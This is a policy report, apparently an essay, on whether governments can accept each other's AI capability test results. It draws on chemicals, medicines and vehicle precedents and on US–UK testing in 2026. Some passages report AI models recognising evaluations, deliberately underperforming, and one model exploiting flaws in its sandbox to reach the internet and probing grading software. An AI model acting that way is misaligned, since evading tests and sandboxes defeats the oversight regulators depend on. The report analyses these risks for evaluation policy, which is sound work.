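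Under ICH guidance, a regulator that doubts whether foreign trial results apply to its own population can ask for a bridging study rather than a full repeat of the trial. A bridging study is a smaller trial that checks whether the dose and effects carry over. It often costs much less than repeating the trial, and it addresses the regulator's specific doubt.

The ICH was closed to new members at first, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It became a non-profit body under Swiss law in 2015 (ICH, 2021) and has since admitted regulators from many more countries, including China's in 2017. Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, bringing membership to 25 (SBE News, 2025). Before joining, a regulator must put at least three core guidelines into effect, on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials, so newcomers have to adopt some rules they had no vote on.

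### Twenty-one years to share factory inspections

Regulators also inspect the factories that make medicines, and for a long time European and American inspectors often visited the same ones. In 1998, the EU and the United States signed an agreement to rely on each other's inspections. It gave the FDA three years to decide whether each European inspectorate was equivalent to its own. The FDA didn't finish, and this part of the agreement never fully took effect.

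The FDA gained a clear legal power to rely on foreign inspections only in 2012. From 2014 its staff observed audits of European inspectorates. The US and the EU signed a revised agreement in 2017, and that November the FDA began to rely on inspections by eight EU countries. It added the others one by one and recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement.

The arrangement is still limited. Either side can inspect a factory itself if it sees a reason to, and a satisfactory inspection doesn't oblige anyone to approve the medicine made there. The 2017 agreement at first left out human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, and it didn't cover veterinary medicines until 2023.

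This history is discouraging for anyone who wants quick recognition in a new field. European and American inspectors already worked to similar manufacturing standards, their governments were allies, and both would save money. Recognition still took two decades, mainly because the FDA had to assess every national inspectorate separately and lacked a clear legal basis for relying on them.

### Vehicles: accepting the approval itself

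The UN's 1958 Agreement goes furthest, because its members accept each other's approvals. To get a braking system approved, a carmaker takes a sample to a technical service, a laboratory that a national authority has designated. The laboratory tests the sample against a UN regulation, and if it passes, the authority approves that type. The authority must also check that the factory can keep producing brakes that match the sample. Approved parts carry a mark with the letter E and a number for the approving country, such as E1 for Germany.

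Every other member that applies the same regulation must accept the approval without testing the brakes again. Members choose which regulations to apply, so a country that applies the one on brakes but not the one on headlamps must accept a German approval of brakes but not one of headlamps. If a country finds that products don't match the approved type, it can alert the authority that approved them and stop their sale until the problem is fixed.

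The agreement was essentially European until members revised it in 1995. Japan joined in 1998, and other countries outside Europe followed. The United States has never joined, because its government does not issue comparable approvals that it could exchange. Under American safety law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and can sell them without prior government approval. The government later buys some of the vehicles, tests them and can require a recall.

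Governments negotiated a second agreement in 1998 to include countries with such systems. Its members, among them the United States, China, the EU and Japan, develop global technical regulations together. A member that votes for a regulation has to start its own process for adopting it, but can still decide against it. No member has to recognise another's approvals. With a shared regulation, a carmaker may be able to use one design and one test method in several markets, but it still has to prove compliance in each.

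The diesel scandal exposed the weaknesses of recognising approvals. Volkswagen had installed software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. About 8.5 million of these cars were in Europe, where an approval from one EU country is valid in all the others. American regulators had approved Volkswagen's diesel cars too. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the deception by measuring emissions on the road, and the EPA made it public in September 2015.

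When countries have to accept one another's approvals, they need a way to challenge them. In 2016, for example, German officials accused Fiat of selling diesel cars that reduced exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, when the official test lasted about 20. Fiat denied using illegal software, and Italy, which had approved the cars, defended its decision. Germany couldn't withdraw an Italian approval, so it asked the European Commission to mediate, and in 2017 the Commission opened a legal case against Italy. Since 2020, EU law has allowed the Commission to test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

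### What recognition has depended on

The more countries have agreed on, the more they can accept from each other. Members of the 1958 Agreement share both a test and a pass mark, so the others can accept one authority's approval. OECD countries share test methods but not a common level of acceptable risk, so they accept each other's data and each decides whether the risk is acceptable. AI developers and governments don't yet have common thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the most realistic things for them to accept from each other are test data or inspections of testers.

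Sharing test results requires checks on the people who run the tests as well as a common method. In the chemicals system, national inspectors visit laboratories and the OECD evaluates the inspectors. The FDA spent years observing European inspectors before it relied on them. These checks have to continue, as the rejected American study shows. They also have to cover the commercial relationship between tester and client. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories worked for the companies whose products it tested, and carmakers pay the technical services that test their cars. A manufacturer that can choose among several authorities may also prefer the most lenient one.

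Regulators need legal authority to rely on foreign work, and a country's system has to produce something that others can accept. The FDA lacked that authority for many years, and American vehicle safety law doesn't meet the second requirement. Agreement on test methods would not have solved either problem.

Someone also needs a strong reason to want test results recognised across borders. Chemical companies pay for repeated tests, and a full set for one pesticide costs €21.5 million. The OECD estimates that avoiding repeat tests through its programme also spares about 33,000 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Repeating an automated AI test is usually much cheaper, so developers have less reason to push governments to accept each other's results. The incentive would be stronger for laboratory uplift trials, which cost far more.

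Recognition of test results has usually started with a small group and expanded later. The OECD added rules on inspection in 1989, eight years after it started, and admitted non-members eight years after that. Starting small made agreement easier, but countries that joined later had little influence over the original rules.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A chemical keeps its composition, so a pesticide tested in Germany should be the same substance that farmers spray in Japan ten years later, apart from measurable impurities. But an AI model can change with an update, a new tool or a different limit on its reasoning. A foreign authority that accepts a test result from March may by June be relying on a test of a version no longer in use.

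Medicines regulators already deal with a milder form of this problem. Many biological medicines are made by living cells, and changing the manufacturing process can slightly alter the product. Under an ICH guideline, manufacturers compare the medicine before and after the change. If laboratory tests show no difference that matters for patients, the changed medicine may not need a new clinical trial. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, from the Swiss medicines regulator Swissmedic, describes plans for an annex on advanced therapies, which include gene and cell therapies.

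AI testers could use the same approach for updates, much as developers already do in the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessments. But it is hard to know which differences matter. Chemists have a fairly good idea which changes to a protein could affect patients, whereas a small update to an AI model can add a tool that makes it much better at hacking while leaving most of its scores unchanged.

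Unlike chemicals, some AI models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. The closest parallel is Volkswagen's cars, which had software that detected emissions tests. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for it in the code, and regulators could add tests on the road. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not be able to find where or how it does so. More realistic tests would help, as road tests did for cars, but inspecting the testing laboratory would not reveal the problem.

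The records of an AI test can also be dangerous, whereas a full report on a poisonous pesticide mostly helps people avoid being poisoned. This makes the chemicals system harder to copy, because it relies on detailed records that inspectors can check.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that regulators of chemicals and medicines have long handled secret data. Under the OECD's 1989 rules, inspectors can see commercially sensitive information but must not disclose it, and unredacted inspection reports go only to regulators and, where appropriate, to the laboratories and companies involved. In 2017 the EU and the FDA agreed to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. In the chemicals system, raw data can also stay at the laboratory, and inspectors travel there to examine it. That arrangement would suit virology questions that an institute doesn't want to send abroad.

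This reply is convincing for trade secrets such as a developer's prompts, but weaker for weapons knowledge. A leaked manufacturing process usually costs one company money, while leaked working instructions for a pathogen could kill many people. Allied governments might accept that risk for a few inspectors with security clearance, but in a system with 45 participating countries, many more people would need to see the material.

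Medicines regulators also handle uncertain methods. After a public consultation described on EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements* page, the ICH adopted a paper in June 2024 on real-world data, which comes from sources such as patient records instead of controlled trials. Swissmedic reports that the ICH finished an annex in 2026 on using such data in clinical trials. Regulators agreed on what companies should explain before every question about these methods had an answer, and they kept the right to find a particular study unconvincing. AI testing institutes could do the same with uplift trials.

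Medicines regulators can eventually check their methods against what happens to patients. If a drug removes plaques but patients don't improve, later trials can show that plaques were a poor guide. Testers can't stage a large-scale weapons attack, and they hope never to see enough real ones to learn from. They can check whether a written test predicts success in a harmless laboratory exercise, but not how well that exercise predicts an attack. Recognizing each other's results would spare institutes from repeating tests, but if those tests measured the wrong thing, every country that accepted the results would make the same mistake.

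## Accepting another country's AI test results

No government seems to have a legal duty to accept another's dangerous capability tests of an AI model. The closest practical case is the partnership between the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, which the two governments set out in a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one public model together, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. The published summary doesn't mention either institute relying on the other's results, and it doesn't promise either one access to any company's model.

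### Joint tests with separate tasks

In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests of Sonnet, although they describe the exercise as joint (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They used a similar agent design, discussed methods and interpretation, and gave Anthropic their first findings before release.

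| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cybench, 40 public tasks | 47 tasks, of which 32 were private |
| Biology | LAB-Bench, public multiple-choice questions | Findings not published |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a set of machine-learning tasks | Its own agent tasks |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | Known attacks, including attacks on agents |

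Only the US institute published its biology results, as the UK institute withheld its findings on both models. Sonnet was worse than human experts on cloning and laboratory protocols, about level with them on reading data tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. These questions concern ordinary research, and the US institute noted that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. A third country that wanted to rely on the partnership would therefore have had no published evidence of what either model knew about such weapons.

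The hacking results show how hard it would have been to replace one institute's work with the other's. The report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also includes scores for Sonnet. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench | 35% | 45% |
| UK: tasks for technical non-experts | 90% | 79% |
| UK: tasks for cybersecurity apprentices | 46% | 36% |

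The American figures suggested that o1 was the better hacker and the British figures suggested that Sonnet was, so a government that saw only one set would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it was. Neither result is strong evidence. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks, including all 14 that Sonnet solved. If the models were equally able, there would be a one in eight chance that the same model solved all four of the tasks that only one of them solved. The UK institute considered the gap in its own results to be within the margin of error. Its apprentice figure for o1 is also uncertain, because the report's summary gives 46% and the detailed results give 36%.

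Sonnet's scores also changed between the two reports. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one task. Its score on the British apprentice tasks rose from 36% on 14 tasks to 46% on 13. The first report covered a pre-release version, which may explain some of the change.

Dividing the work gave both governments a wider view of each model than either could have produced alone in the short time available. But neither institute repeated the other's tests, so the exercise couldn't show whether one could safely rely on the other. At most, a partner could have accepted the measurements, because the reports contain no verdict to adopt. Both warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release.

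### The dispute over early access

A partner can contribute measurements only if it has access to the model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the US government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

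An American evaluator, METR (2026), did get access to Mythos 5.1, for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, to assess the model's ability to do AI research. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment could not replace AISI's hacking tests because it covered a different capability.

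Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, which helped explain AISI's exclusion. According to Stan (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, and that it was working with the government to include international partners quickly.

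By then the companies had released their next models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Politico's sources suggested the request covered these models too.

On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

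The American position was not unreasonable. A model that can find flaws in important software could put American networks at risk, and a government may want to repair those networks before more people get the model. A partner that goes second can still test the model, but it may have too little time. Suppose a developer allows ten working days for government tests before release and the American review takes seven. In the remaining three days, AISI might run its automated tests but could hardly explore how much more the model can do with better tools and prompts. If the American review takes all ten days, AISI can test the model only after its release.

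The quick reversal suggests that the partnership can survive a disagreement, but it also shows that AISI's access has little protection. The reports describe a request from one White House office and a change of mind after lobbying, with no published rule that either side could have invoked. The memorandum gave British ministers no right to demand the models, and the companies cooperated with AISI voluntarily.

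### The American centre's independence

Without the models, Britain could have relied on the US centre's results, but fewer and fewer were available. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

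Two former officials told the Associated Press about the centre's informal reporting line to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had made the September request to withhold models from Britain. If the report is right, Cairncross would help manage the American tests and have a say in when allies could run their own.

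Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Both could be true. The concern for a foreign government is whether the centre would pass on a finding that embarrassed a leading American company. An outsider would struggle to tell, because silence could mean that the centre found nothing, did not test the model, or had a result that someone decided not to release.

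AISI isn't independent of politicians either, since it belongs to a government department. Recognition doesn't strictly require independence from government. The chemicals system also relies on public inspectorates, but the OECD evaluates them. No one evaluates AI testing institutes in this way, so each government has to judge the other's institute for itself.

### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

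The EU has a legal mechanism for relying on foreign assessors, but it was not designed for frontier models. Article 39 of the AI Act concerns notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries authorise to check certain products before they go on sale. An assessor established outside the EU can do this work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the assessor meets the requirements for European notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

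Recital 127 encourages mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessor is based, and says the Commission should actively pursue agreements with other countries. A recital helps people interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, so the Commission doesn't have to reach any such agreement.

If the EU and the UK signed a mutual recognition agreement, a British laboratory could assess a high-risk system, such as certain facial recognition software, and issue the certificate that European law requires. AISI still couldn't certify Claude or GPT for the European market. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, under which developers evaluate their own models and the AI Office supervises them. These models don't need a certificate from a notified body, so Article 39, which allows foreign laboratories to act as notified bodies, doesn't apply to them.

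A notified body might assess a general-purpose model indirectly, as a component of a high-risk system. It would examine whether the whole system met the rules for its intended use, so a company selling face recognition software wouldn't need a certificate about the underlying model's knowledge of pathogens.

The AI Office has more flexible options. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, so it might be able to use people with experience at a foreign institute, though they would be running a new test rather than accepting an existing one. The Commission can also treat a foreign report as evidence and weigh it on its merits. That saves work when the report is convincing, but a developer can't count on the Commission finding it so.

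### What developers can reuse under the Code

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers two ways to rely on existing work. The first lets a signatory do less testing if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already gone through a full assessment. The signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so the reference model will usually be one of its own. This spares a company from repeating its own work but does little to help countries accept each other's test results.

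The provisions on outside evaluators are more useful for that purpose. Evaluators need expertise and good information security, but do not appear to need to be European. A developer could therefore give AISI's test results to the AI Office as part of the outside evaluation the Code calls for, provided that AISI agreed and had tested a suitable version of the model for the right risks.

Suppose AISI tests a model for hacking and biological weapons but not for manipulation, which the Code also covers. The developer could use AISI's results for the first two risks and hire another evaluator for manipulation. The AI Office would receive all the results and could still reject the developer's conclusion. This arrangement would not commit the AI Office to accepting AISI's results, but it would prevent some duplicate testing without a new treaty.

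Accepting AISI's tests would also make European compliance partly dependent on the US government. If the White House again asked developers to withhold models from AISI, a company that had planned to use its tests in Europe would have to find another evaluator at short notice. METR or another American organisation could probably do some of the work, but few private evaluators can match a government institute's knowledge of weapons.

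### California's provision for federal rules

California's SB 53 allows a narrower form of recognition. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it breaks them, it also breaks California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer meet the conditions.

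This is well designed for its purpose because it prevents double reporting without letting a company choose a weaker rule. California may soon have a federal rule to designate. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. California would need to see the details, including the deadlines and which incidents count.

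But the provision covers only incidents, not capability tests, and only federal rules. A developer that had sent a full report to the AI Office in Brussels, or had passed every test at AISI, would still have to file a separate report with California, though it could reuse the same text. The legislature could add a similar clause for test results, but it would first have to decide what a foreign test should be equivalent to, because the state requires a company only to follow the company's own framework.

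Britain, by contrast, doesn't require a test, so ministers can rely on any foreign result they find convincing. For the same reason, it can't offer other countries a faster route to approval in return.

### An agreement on measurements between the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK could still copy the chemicals system by agreeing to recognise each other's measurements of risk, while each decides separately what to do about them.

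Suppose AISI reports that a model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and states the model version, token budget and tools used. Under such an agreement, the AI Office would accept that figure unless it had a specific reason to doubt it. The Office might then conclude that the model needs stronger safeguards in Europe, while British ministers decide that existing safeguards are enough.

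AISI could contribute experienced testers and a large collection of private tasks, while the AI Office has a small evaluation unit but can legally demand information and access. There is a modest precedent in the post-Brexit trade agreement, in which the EU and the UK recognised each other's inspections of medicine factories. Britain also asked for general recognition of product assessments, but the two sides did not agree on it, so an AI agreement would need its own justification.

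Confidentiality would be an early obstacle. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI tests models by consent and has no regulatory powers, so it's doubtful whether it counts as a regulator. The EU and the UK could name a British regulator as the official recipient, or the UK could give AISI a legal role. AISI would also need developers' permission to share what it learns under its agreements with them.

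An agreement to presume that another country's AI test results are correct should list the reasons for ending that presumption. These could include a different model version, signs that the model refused tasks, or a fault in the scoring. Without such a list, either side could reject any inconvenient result. The list would also have to cover later changes to the product, such as new tools.

Finally, an EU–UK agreement would depend on access to models that are mostly American. If the US government restricted early access for both the EU and the UK, they might have no new test results to exchange until a model was public. The AI Office could use its legal powers once the developer offered the model in Europe, but that could be weeks after its American release.

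### Calls for common oversight

Some governments want an international system instead of a series of bilateral ones. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement on frontier AI. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*).

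The statement asks companies to introduce transparent safety measures, including mandatory pre-release tests and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluations. It also asks UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

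Most countries will never have an institute that can test whether a frontier model helps people make biological weapons. They will have to accept someone else's results or have none. An international body could help by checking the testers, as the OECD does for inspectors of chemical laboratories. That would be a much smaller task than testing every model itself.

The statement can achieve less because the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, did not sign it. The UK, France, Japan and India did not sign either. Signatories can impose conditions on models sold in their markets, as the EU already does, but they can't require an American company to let foreigners test a model it has not yet offered abroad. The statement also doesn't commit signatories to accept each other's tests.

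Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to reach a different agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November 2026 that the Compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

All six large countries missing from the September statement belong to the G20, so the Compact could include both the United States and China, but it would have to satisfy both. Trump has argued, as Butcher notes, that American developers should largely police themselves, while Chinese regulators concentrate on content. A text that all G20 members accept may well endorse "independent checks" without specifying who counts as independent, what they must check or who must accept the results.

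Even a vague text could be useful if it led to work on one of these details. Members could, for example, agree on the qualifications of an independent evaluator and let each country decide when to require one. A British negotiator might also seek a commitment that partners can test models before release. After the events of September, that would help AISI more than another statement of principles.

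### Which conditions exist already

Older systems for recognizing foreign test results depended on common methods, checks on testers, and legal authority to accept the results. AI testing also depends on access to the model, because a tester can't buy an unreleased model the way a laboratory buys a chemical.

| Condition | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed method | The Network's guide to automated benchmarks | A final method for uplift trials, and common rules for agents and private weapons tests |
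| Accredited testers | Qualifications for outside evaluators in the EU Code | A body that inspects evaluators and government institutes |
| Equal access to models | Voluntary access for AISI, reportedly restored in October | A commitment that partners get the same version and enough time |
| Duty to accept | Nothing for dangerous capability tests | A law or treaty that requires authorities to accept results |

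Agreement on test methods is the furthest advanced, at least for simple tests. Accrediting testers would take longer, but governments could start without a treaty by letting experts from one institute observe a complete test at another, as American medicines inspectors did in Europe. A duty to accept results should come last, because governments that adopted one now would have to trust testers that nobody has examined and methods that still leave out the most important evidence about biological weapons.

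Equal access is the most fragile condition, since a government can end it with a phone call. Partners can depend on it less by checking saved results. Suppose AISI accepts an American test of 100 answers but re-marks 20 of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 100 marks are wrong, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. AISI would need the questions and answers but not the model. It could catch careless marking this way, but it couldn't learn what the model would have done with better tools or more attempts.

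## Whether assessments should be standardized

Before one government can accept another's results, the two have to decide how much of the assessment should be the same in both countries. The heads of three leading American developers support common requirements, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they disagree about who should have final authority. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an international forum led by the United States.

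The harm a faulty common test could do depends on whether its results can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one. A faulty common test would therefore produce misleading advice under OpenAI's plan and a wrong legal decision under Anthropic's.

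### What a common assessment would gain

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes the testing in the most detail. Developers would voluntarily give the standards body their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the body's testing protocol had proved effective, models would have to pass it to enter the US market. Hassabis hopes this would become a starting point for international standards.

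There is good evidence that testers need more comparable results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory conclusions about safety. Each benchmark has its own main measure, so nobody can rank models across different risks without running the tests again. Only two of the 40 weight failures by severity. In the others, sending an unnecessary notification can count the same as transferring $10,000 to the wrong account.

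*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers also use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices in uplift studies, and that existing studies often have too few participants or no control group. It proposes adding a third condition to the usual two-group trial, in which the model attempts the same tasks alone. This shows whether participants added anything or only passed on the model's answers.

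Standards could also reduce duplicated work. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into specific assessment criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that this would produce reusable evidence and let institutions trust each other's work. Most of the work saved would be on uplift studies, which can take months.

A third argument for standardization is that, without it, developers could pick the easiest tester. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, a 2023 proposal, lists races to the bottom among the field's problems. *Would more model evals teams be good* suggests that one could happen if evaluators competed to find bugs that are easy to detect while rare, catastrophic ones went unnoticed. No published case seems to show a developer choosing an AI evaluator for its leniency, so this is still a prediction.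 A common test would only partly solve the problem, because a lenient tester could still use weak prompts or mark the results generously.

Countries would need comparable measurements to enforce a limit on AI development. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for compatible international ways to measure capabilities and decide when development should slow or stop. A company that stops at a limit loses ground to any rival whose tester measures the same ability less thoroughly. This is probably the best argument for common tests, since publishing the details of each test would not be enough to settle a dispute over whether a company had reached the limit.

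### Whether the methods are ready

Looking back on its early evaluations, UK AISI judged the science too immature for evaluations to certify that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives one reason. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of hacking questions, it will probably do about as well on similar questions. But attackers aren't limited to such questions and may get more out of the model, so the score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

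Even a sensible measure can work badly as a fixed rule. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. They give a ratio of five as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. If a regulator adopted five as a threshold, a model that raised novices' success rate from 1% to 5% would reach it. A model that raised the rate from 40% to 80% would have a ratio of only two, although it enabled ten times as many additional people to succeed. No model could reach the threshold from a baseline of 40%, because even perfect performance gives a ratio of 2.5.

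New kinds of model can also pose risks that no existing test covers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested an unreleased model on long tasks. In one, the model was instructed to post its results on a public website, but its test environment blocked internet access. It spent an hour finding and exploiting flaws in the environment until it could post them. In another, it looked for a way into the grading software to see other models' solutions. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing evaluations had not captured these risks and paused the model's deployment. A standard based on the evaluations of that time would also have missed these risks.

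*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji et al., 2025) finds problems with both fixed benchmarks and improvised, case-by-case testing. Governments already base decisions on these methods, so waiting for better ones before standardizing would leave them with the same weaknesses and less comparable results.

### Training to a known test

SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software, is one of the few benchmarks that several developers cite in their work on cyber risk. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file in up to 76% of cases for projects in the benchmark but in at most 53% for projects outside it, probably because they had memorised part of the material.

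In early 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The benchmark had given developers a common measure, but its faults affected all of their scores.

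Developers can also train for a test's style without seeing its questions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers. The win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix.

These examples concern tests on which developers want high scores. On a test of weapons knowledge, a developer may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay release. Training to such a test would mean teaching the model to refuse or fail the known questions while it kept similar knowledge. Accidental memorisation is a safer error, because it raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous. There is much less published evidence about training that lowers the score, which is more worrying.

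Hassabis proposes that the standards body replace saturated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write private tests without the developers' help. This would make it much harder for models to memorise the tests, but a model can also learn to recognise a test's general form.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, with a mix of both in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

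If every tester used one standard format, models might learn to recognise it more easily. This would make the results unreliable only if a model then underperformed deliberately, but a model that did so could mislead every tester at once. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that some models can underperform deliberately when told to, but that AISI had not detected any doing so unprompted in its test runs. AISI also warned that its detection methods may work less well on more capable models.

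### Who sets the level

A standard that every participant must accept may end up only as strict as the most reluctant participant allows. Similar pressure exists within a single country. In the United States, the White House's period for early access recently shrank from a proposed 90 days to 30, and New York's legislators dropped mandatory audits. A low common standard does little harm if governments and companies can exceed it, but it does more harm if it replaces stricter rules, as a weak federal law could if it overrode state laws.

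Incumbents could also write the rules to suit themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for pre-release tests and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

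Their model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Kahn describes its mixed record. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticised Hassabis's plan because it starts with voluntary tests. He called for a clear path to mandatory tests and for independent audits.

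Standardization could also hurt small companies, even if nobody intends it. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), which is about quantum technology, notes that certification creates fixed costs. A €2 million test takes 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns €20 billion, but 2% of the revenue of one that earns €100 million. Hassabis and Lehane would both exempt developers far from the frontier, which would protect most start-ups. But a start-up that built a frontier model would have to pass tests that its largest rivals had helped design.

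On the other hand, the lower cross-border costs that *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* expects from standardized evaluations could help new companies enter the market. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends mainly on the price of the test and who can change the test.

### Two tests with the same blind spot

A standard can also cause separate assessments to miss the same problems. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a benchmark measures how thoroughly a tester searches a fixed set of harms, so no human or machine working within that set will find a harm outside it. Using non-English prompts, Gaikwad found harmful behaviour in a current open-weight model that English benchmarks had missed. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes a similar point about the US centre's draft guidelines. Testers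 who reach models only through the programming interface and look mainly at accuracy may not learn how the product behaves for the people who use it.

Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability, and that each of two assessments has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4%. If both use the same test, and the misses come from a flaw in that test, the second assessment fails whenever the first does. The chance that both miss the capability is still 20%.

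Most real pairs of tests fall somewhere between these figures. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16*r*.

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both assessments miss the capability is 12%, and if the first has missed it, the second has a 60% chance of missing it too.

A second test also adds false alarms. The table assumes that each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, that the false alarms are as correlated as the misses, and that officials act if either test raises an alarm.

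| Second test | Both miss a dangerous model | At least one flags a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| The same test again | 20% | 10% |
| A different test, with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| A different test, with independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| A weaker test that misses 40%, with independent errors | 8% | 19% |

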